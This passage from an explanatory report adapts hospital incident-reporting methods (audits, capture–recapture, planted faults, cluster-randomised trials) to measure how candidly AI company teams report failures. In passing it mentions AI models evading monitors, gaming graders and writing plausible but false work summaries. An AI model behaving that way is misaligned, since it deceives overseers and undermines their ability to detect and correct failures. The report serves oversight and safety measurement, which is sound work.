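Outcomes that nobody can plausibly relabel, most clearly deaths, are the hardest to distort. Barnett prefers the risk of death per flight for other reasons, namely that it reflects what passengers fear most and gives an airline credit for the passengers who survive a crash. But serious outcomes are rare. Even 44.7 million flights weren't enough to tell whether one large airline was more dangerous than another, so an AI developer won't learn much from comparing two serious incidents this year with one last year.

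A company can get more data by counting a few narrowly defined events that leave traces in its systems. Howell and colleagues suggest that the NHS define a small number of specific incidents for hospitals to report nationally, as Hong Kong does. An AI company could measure the share of tests meant to run offline that contacted an outside address. A program could find these tests in the logs, so the figure wouldn't drop if people didn't report them.

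Such a measure covers only failures that somebody thought of in advance, so the company would need a separate reporting channel for unexpected ones. A team under pressure to improve the measure might also stop labelling tests as offline, so the company would have to record which tests are offline before they start.

An independent count of failures would help with a wider range of them. For example, people outside the team could read a random sample of logs and count the failures they find. The company could compare this count with the number of reports, as the SAFE Loop trial does with patient records. If both fall, the team is probably having fewer failures.

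It also helps to look at what happens after a report. The American inspectors found that hospitals investigated few of the harm events they captured, and that even fewer investigations led to improvements. A company could track how many reports led to a change, but a team can close a ticket without fixing the cause. A better test is whether the same fault returns. If an engineer repairs a settings template in March and somebody finds the same wrong database key in June, the company knows that the repair failed.

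Howell and colleagues suspect that the most valuable part of the English reports is the free text, where staff describe what happened, and they suggest that hospitals concentrate on why incidents occur instead of how often. An AI company could follow this advice fairly easily. Ten reports about the same flaky test would then matter less than one report describing a previously unknown way for a model to evade its monitor.

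The company could still use the number of reports to decide when to ask questions, as long as nobody's bonus depended on it. A team that runs hundreds of evaluations and reports nothing for three months is worth visiting. It may have had little to report, or an engineer may have stopped reporting after never hearing back about an earlier incident.

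## How could an AI company test whether a routine works?

An AI company could start a weekly safety round in some of its teams, chosen at random, and compare them with teams that carry on as usual. It would need to count each team's reports and separately estimate how many reportable events occurred. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether a rise in reports meant that people had become more candid or that more was going wrong. AI companies keep detailed logs, so they can make this estimate more easily than hospitals can. The trial would need a lot of teams. Under plausible assumptions, a six-month trial needs about 13 teams in each group to detect a doubling of reports, and about 33 to detect a 50% rise.

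### What to measure

Every obvious measure can improve for the wrong reason, or get worse while the routine is working.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rate | Reports per team-month, or per 1,000 runs | Also rises when more goes wrong |
| Near-miss ratio | Near misses reported for each incident reported | Also rises when people stop reporting incidents |
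| Time to report | Days from the event to the report | Leaves out events that nobody reports |
| Completeness | Share of reports that name the run, the time, what happened and what contributed | A demand for detail may put people off |
| Share acted on | Reports that led to a change, divided by all reports | Falls when reports arrive faster than repairs |
| Psychological safety and safety climate | Average survey scores | People may give the answers they think the company wants |
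| Fidelity | Share of planned meetings held, and of the script followed | A team can follow the script and still keep quiet |

Suppose a team normally reports three events a quarter, each one day after it happens. In its first safety round, people also remember and report two events from 30 and 60 days earlier. The average time to report jumps from one day to almost 19, although the only change is that the team has learned of two more events. The company can avoid this by timing only events that happen after the routine begins.

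The share of reports acted on has a similar flaw. If reports rise from 10 to 30 and repairs rise from 8 to 15, the share falls from 80% to 50% while the team fixes nearly twice as many problems. It makes sense to track the number of repairs as well.

Completeness matters because a bare report often doesn't show anyone where to start investigating. Berdahl and colleagues expected ordinary hospital reports to include only 0.7 contributing factors on average. If an engineer reports "test reached the internet", adding "settings copied from an old template" probably saves somebody a day's work.

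A survey of teams needs more people than a survey of unrelated individuals, because members of a team tend to give similar answers. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015) gives the standard correction: divide the number of answers by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of people in each team and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between teams. With eight people per team and a ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 2.4, so 208 completed surveys provide about as much information as 87 from unrelated people.

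Checking whether teams followed the routine helps mainly when a trial finds no effect. If half the teams skipped most of their meetings, the company has learned that the meetings are hard to sustain, but little about how they affect reporting. Berdahl and colleagues planned to interview 10 managers and 22 nurses about how often nurses had heard of the programme, whether everyone on the unit knew about it, and whether nurses in the control group had come across it. An AI company could ask its engineers the same questions.

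The company should choose one main measure before the trial starts. If it waits until it has seen the results for all seven, somebody will be tempted to pick the one that improved.

### Counting events without relying on reports

The most direct way to get an independent count is an audit, in which people from outside the team read a sample of logs and record every reportable event they find. Hospital researchers do the same with patients' records. For example, Sari, Sheldon and Cracknell reviewed the records of 1,006 admissions to a British hospital for *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents* (2007).

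Auditors should choose most of the logs at random. A search for suspicious transcripts finds more events per hour, but it can miss a whole group of them, as Anthropic's first search for break-ins did.

An automated monitor can scan every log, but some of its alerts are false alarms, so the number of alerts isn't the number of real events. If a monitor raises 500 alerts and reviewers find that 10 out of a random 50 are real, the best estimate is 100 real events. Reviewers can also dismiss real alerts. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. To catch such mistakes, a second reviewer could recheck a sample of the dismissed alerts.

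Another drawback of using monitors as an independent count is that they alert staff to events. If an engineer files a report after an alert, the two sources agree because the alert led to the report. The company can't withhold urgent alerts for a trial, so it should record whether a person or a monitor detected each event first, and separately analyse those that a monitor detected first.

The third method is to plant harmless faults and count how many of them staff report. For example, the company could change a settings file to say that a test has internet access when the network has no outside connection. If staff report six of 20 planted faults, they seem to report about 30% of faults of that kind.

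*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) traces this technique to Mills, a software engineer who planted errors in programs in 1972 to estimate how many real ones remained. It cites research in which planted errors gave good estimates of the remaining easy errors but poor estimates of the difficult ones. People who invent faults tend to invent ones they could imagine finding. Twenty faults is also a small sample, so the true share in the example could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%.

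An AI company should plant faults carefully. A gameable grader in a real training run wouldn't be harmless, given what Anthropic's model learned from flawed environments. The company should tell staff that it sometimes plants faults, promise not to judge anyone by them, and reply quickly to each report so that nobody spends an afternoon investigating a fake. Even so, an engineer who finds a real open connection may assume it's a test and ignore it. Anthropic's models similarly mistook real companies' systems for part of an exercise.

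### Estimating what nobody found

Both staff and auditors will miss some events. A company can estimate how many using capture–recapture, a method biologists developed to count wild animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and release them, then catch more and see how many are marked. If few are, the lake probably holds many fish.

Suppose staff report 30 events in a quarter, an audit of the same work finds 40, and 12 events appear in both. Staff reported 12 of the 40 events that the audit found, or 30%. If their 30 reports also cover 30% of all events, the total is about 100. The usual formula, 30 × 40 / 12, also gives 100.

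| | Audit found it | Audit missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reported it | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Staff didn't report it | 28 | 42 (estimated) | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Staff and auditors together found 58 of an estimated 100 events, so about 42 remain unknown. Because the two groups had only 12 events in common, chance alone could easily move the estimated total to anywhere between about 75 and 145.

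Software inspectors have used the same reasoning to decide when to stop looking for defects, according to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014). If most defects appear on only one inspector's list, many more probably remain.

The calculation assumes that an event's chance of appearing in the audit doesn't depend on whether staff reported it. This is often false, because some events are easy for everyone to find. Suppose there were 50 obvious events and 200 subtle ones. Staff report 24 of the obvious events and 6 of the subtle ones, and the audit finds 24 obvious events and 16 subtle ones. Even if staff and auditors work independently within each group, about 12 events should appear in both sets, nearly all of them obvious. The company would see the same numbers as before and estimate 100 events instead of 250. It would also believe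 that staff reported 30% of events when they reported 12%.

This error may be particularly likely with AI failures if many of them look like ordinary operation, as Kasneci and Kasneci argue. For example, the engineer, the monitor and the auditor could all accept a work summary that is plausible but false.

Boden and Ozonoff (2008) faced the same problem in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, when they compared American insurance claims for workplace injuries with a government survey of employers. An injury that a worker never mentions to a supervisor will rarely enter either record. Boden and Ozonoff couldn't measure how strongly the two records were linked, so they recalculated their results for several possible strengths. In Minnesota, the estimated share of injuries in the insurance records fell from 65% with no link to 52% with a strong one.

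They expressed the link as an odds ratio, which is the odds that an injury appears in one record when it is in the other, divided by the odds when it isn't. A ratio of 1 means no link. The same method works for the AI example, where the number of events that nobody found is 42 multiplied by the odds ratio.

| Odds ratio | Events nobody found | Estimated total | Share that staff reported |
|---|---|---|---|
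| 1 | 42 | 100 | 30% |
| 3 | 126 | 184 | 16% |
| 5 | 210 | 268 | 11% |

The company should therefore treat 100 as a likely minimum and 30% as a likely maximum.

The company can do better by auditing a random sample of runs, because obvious events are then no more likely to be in the sample than subtle ones. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) uses this design to count cases of disease in a closed group, such as a retirement community. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the sample only after voluntary testing has closed, so that it can't influence who comes forward. Similarly, an AI team that knew which runs the auditors would read might report those runs more carefully.

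Suppose a team completes 2,000 runs and reports 30 events. After the deadline for reports, auditors read 200 randomly chosen runs and find seven events that nobody had reported. They read a tenth of the runs, so the best estimate is 70 unreported events and 100 in total. Because this estimate is based on only seven events, the true total could plausibly be from about 60 to 175.

This method still requires auditors to recognise an event when they read about it. If they recognise only 70% of unreported events, there are about 100 unreported events and 130 events in total. The company can estimate that percentage by planting faults in copies of the logs, which is safer than planting them in live work.

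Bad matching raises the estimate instead. If staff and auditors describe the same events differently and nobody matches three of the 12 pairs of reports, the formula gives 133 events instead of 100. Every report should therefore name the run. The company also needs a rule for counting repeated failures, so that staff don't count a gamed grader as one event while auditors count 4,000 gamed attempts.

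The two sources must also cover the same kind of event. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, a Dutch study, compared a review of patient records with complaints, legal claims and incident reports. The review found adverse events in 441 patients, and 348 patients were involved in a complaint, claim or report. Only 16 patients were in both groups, so the formula would give about 9,600 patients with adverse events, more than 20 times as many as the review found. That estimate is meaningless because many of the complaints and reports concerned something other than an adverse event.

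In *Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice*, Wetzels, Wolters and colleagues (2008) used five methods with five family doctors and found 68 adverse events, none of them by more than one method. The formula can't produce an estimate from these results because it would divide by zero.

### Choosing teams at random

A company that wants to test a safety round needs a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole teams at random to hold the round or not, because if only half a team held the meeting, the other half would know about it.

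The two groups of teams should be as similar as possible. Berdahl and colleagues sorted their 20 nursing units into five blocks of four, matched on characteristics such as unit type, patients and size. They then used a random number generator within each block to decide which units would get the programme and which of two waves each would join. An AI company could likewise match evaluation teams with each other and infrastructure teams with each other.

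The statisticians Hayes and Bennett developed a formula for the number of teams such a trial needs, which Rutterford and colleagues restate:

teams per group = 1 + (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(r₁ + r₂)/y + k²(r₁² + r₂²)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ is the monthly number of reports from a team under usual practice, r₂ is the monthly number with the routine, and y is the length of the trial in months. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

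The last input, k, is the coefficient of variation between teams. It measures how much teams' underlying reporting rates differ, as a fraction of the average. If the average is two reports a month and k is 0.5, most teams would average between one and three.

Suppose each team files two reports a month, the trial lasts six months, and the routine doubles reporting to four a month. The first term in the square brackets is (2 + 4)/6 = 1, and the second is 0.25 × (4 + 16) = 5, for a total of 6. The squared difference between the rates is 4. The trial therefore needs 1 + 7.84 × 6/4, or about 13 teams in each group. If the routine raises reporting by only 50%, to three a month, the trial needs about 33 teams in each group. With eight people per team, that is 208 people across both groups for the doubling and 528 for the 50% rise.

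| Design | Teams per group to detect a doubling | Teams per group to detect a 50% rise |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 13 | 33 |
| Twelve months | 12 | 30 |
| No limit on length | 11 | 27 |
| Six months, with good baseline data | 7 | 17 |

A longer trial helps little because it only smooths out the ups and downs in each team's count, which is the first term in the brackets. The second term is much larger and comes from some teams always reporting more than others, which extra months don't change.

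Baseline data help more, because the company can adjust for how much each team reported before the trial. The last row of the table assumes a correlation of 0.8 between a team's reporting before and during the trial, which cuts the unexplained variation from 0.5 to about 0.3. A correlation that high is optimistic for teams whose work changes often. If the correlation is only 0.3, subtracting each team's earlier count would require 40% more teams than ignoring the baseline, under Rutterford and colleagues' formulas. A statistical model that uses the earlier count as a predictor would require about 9% fewer teams than ignoring the baseline.

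Nobody knows the right value of k for AI teams. Berdahl and colleagues considered values from 0.01 to 0.20 for their nursing units. At 0.20, an AI trial would need about 12 teams per group to detect a 50% rise. But AI teams do more varied work than hospital wards, so a value above 0.20 seems safer until a company checks its own records. Rutterford and colleagues advise against trials with few clusters, because the two groups can easily differ by chance.

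### When the routine spreads

Control teams may pick up parts of the routine, which trialists call contamination. For example, an engineer might change teams and keep asking the routine's questions, or two teams might share a chat room where one starts posting its near misses. If contamination raised reporting in the control teams from 2 to 2.5 reports a month, while teams with the routine filed 4, the trial would need about 24 teams per group instead of 13.

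Berdahl and colleagues expected some contamination from nurses who move between units, and they excluded nurses who spend half their time or less on a unit from its surveys. An AI company could randomise whole departments to keep teams that work closely together in the same group, but it would then have fewer groups to compare, which would also weaken the trial.

Repairs can also spread to the control teams. If a team with the routine fixes a shared settings template, the control teams immediately get the fix and have fewer events too, so the trial will understate how many events the routine prevented. The company shouldn't withhold the repair, but it should log which repairs reached both groups.

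Managers may more readily accept a staggered rollout, because every team eventually gets the routine. For example, 24 teams could start in four groups of six, in months three, five, seven and nine, in a random order. In month six, 12 teams would hold the safety round and 12 wouldn't yet. The company would compare teams within the same month. If a rival disclosed a break-in in month eight, reports might rise on every team, and a company that only compared reports before and after the rollout could mistake that rise for an effect of the safety round.

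NIH, the American government's medical research agency, lists 21 trials that one of its programmes has supported under everyday conditions. Ten assigned groups to parallel arms, and five used a staggered rollout. *Evaluation of a novel device for the management of high blood pressure*, the plan for a staggered trial in maternity care, describes two useful precautions. The researchers ordered the sites so that those with many events were not concentrated at the start or the end, and they told each site its start date only two months ahead. AI teams could manage with even less notice, since learning to run a ten-minute meeting takes about an hour.

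The staggered design leaves no control group at the end, which is a serious weakness. If enthusiasm fades after a year, the company will have nothing to compare the teams with. A parallel trial is better for testing whether an effect lasts.

### Keeping reports and events apart

The SAFE Loop trial is a good model because one group of people assesses the reports and another counts the events. Two analysts independently decide whether each report describes the unit's target event, and an expert settles any disagreements. The event count comes from the review of patients' records, so a unit can't lower it by filing fewer reports.

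Berdahl and colleagues also found a source of near misses in the notes that the hospital's pharmacists routinely make when they correct a medication order before it reaches a patient. These notes are separate from incident reports, and the researchers treat them as clues to possible errors.

AI teams have something similar in the change history of their software. Auditors could draw a random sample of changes to settings files and ask what each one corrected. A change labeled "fix network settings" might turn out to have closed an open connection that nobody reported. Ordinary log audits would miss that connection if the engineer closed it before the test began, so sampling changes may be the best way to count near misses.

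Unlike the hospital, the company could measure the reporting probability directly. To detect a rise from 10% to 25% in the share of events that staff report, it would need about 97 audited events per group, according to another of Rutterford and colleagues' formulas. This assumes that events in the same team are no more alike than events in different teams. If one run in 20 contains an event, auditors would have to read about 1,940 runs per group.

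Events in the same team are probably alike, since some teams report much more than others. With 13 teams per group and a ρ of 0.1, the number rises to about 340 events, or 6,800 runs. At ten minutes a run, reading them would take over 1,100 hours for each group. An AI model could read the logs first, and people could then check everything it flags and a random sample of the rest.

### What differs from a hospital

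Detailed logs make testing much easier. An AI company can record every command that a model runs, whereas a patient's chart contains only what somebody chose to write down. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of AI agents may not record enough to trace an incident, and that logging what users do raises privacy concerns.

Changing definitions make testing harder. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a set of categories based on the technology of ten years ago would now put most incidents under "other". If a company starts treating false work summaries as reportable halfway through a trial, reports will rise in both groups. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026), which uses related methods to estimate unrecorded deaths at sea, warns that sources with inconsistent definitions can bias the result. An AI company could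 keep one definition for the whole trial, even if its everyday rules change. It could also save the full text of every report so that analysts can reclassify them all at the end.

Short projects are another obstacle. A nursing unit will still exist in a year, but an AI team may finish its model and split up after four months, leaving no later data to compare with its baseline. Sudden reorganisations are also common. In 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, while its product teams paused most new features. A trial with a control group can still give valid results if such a change affects both groups equally. The company should still recruit a few spare teams and decide beforehand how to handle people who change teams.

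The small number of AI companies, and their secrecy, make it harder to run a large trial and to learn from it. A start-up with six teams can't run the trial described above. A large developer can, but may not want to publish how many failures it found. Even the SAFE Loop trial covers only one hospital, whose leaders are unusually committed, and Berdahl and colleagues say it is uncertain how well their results will apply elsewhere. Several AI companies could run the same trial and publish only the percentage changes, which would reveal less about each company's failures. An outside monitor, like the one that reviews the SAFE Loop trial, could confirm that nobody had left out an unwelcome result.

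AI agents make testing harder because the amount of work they do can change quickly. If a team's agents complete twice as many tasks by the end of the trial, its reports per month may double without any change in candour. Reports per 1,000 tasks would be a better measure. The company should also use the same version of its monitor for the independent count throughout the trial, since an upgraded version could find more events even if no more had occurred.

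Agents make testing easier in other respects. A company can give an agent the same task hundreds of times, with and without a question at the end about what went wrong, which it can't do with a team meeting. It can also plant faults in these tasks without taking up engineers' time, then check each answer against the log. Such a test could produce thousands of observations within days. However, it would show how well the agents report their own failures, and the company would still need the slower trial to learn about its engineers.

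### Reading the results

Suppose that before the trial, staff in the teams with the routine reported 20 of an estimated 100 events. The table shows what different results would suggest, assuming that the amount of work stays the same and nothing changes in the control teams.

| Reports | Independent count | Invented result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | 32 of 80 (40%) | People report a larger share, and the repairs are preventing events |
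| Up | Unchanged | 40 of 100 (40%) | People report a larger share, but the repairs haven't prevented much yet |
| Up | Up by less | 60 of 150 (40%) | People report a larger share, but more is going wrong |
| Up | Up by more | 30 of 200 (15%) | Reports rose only because more is going wrong |
| Down | Down by more | 15 of 50 (30%) | Far fewer events occur, and people report a larger share of them |
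| Down | Down by less | 8 of 80 (10%) | Somewhat fewer events occur, but people report a smaller share |
| Down | Unchanged | 10 of 100 (10%) | People report less, or mention events in the meeting and nobody records them |
| Down | Up | 10 of 125 (8%) | More is going wrong and the company hears of less, so it should find out why before it continues |
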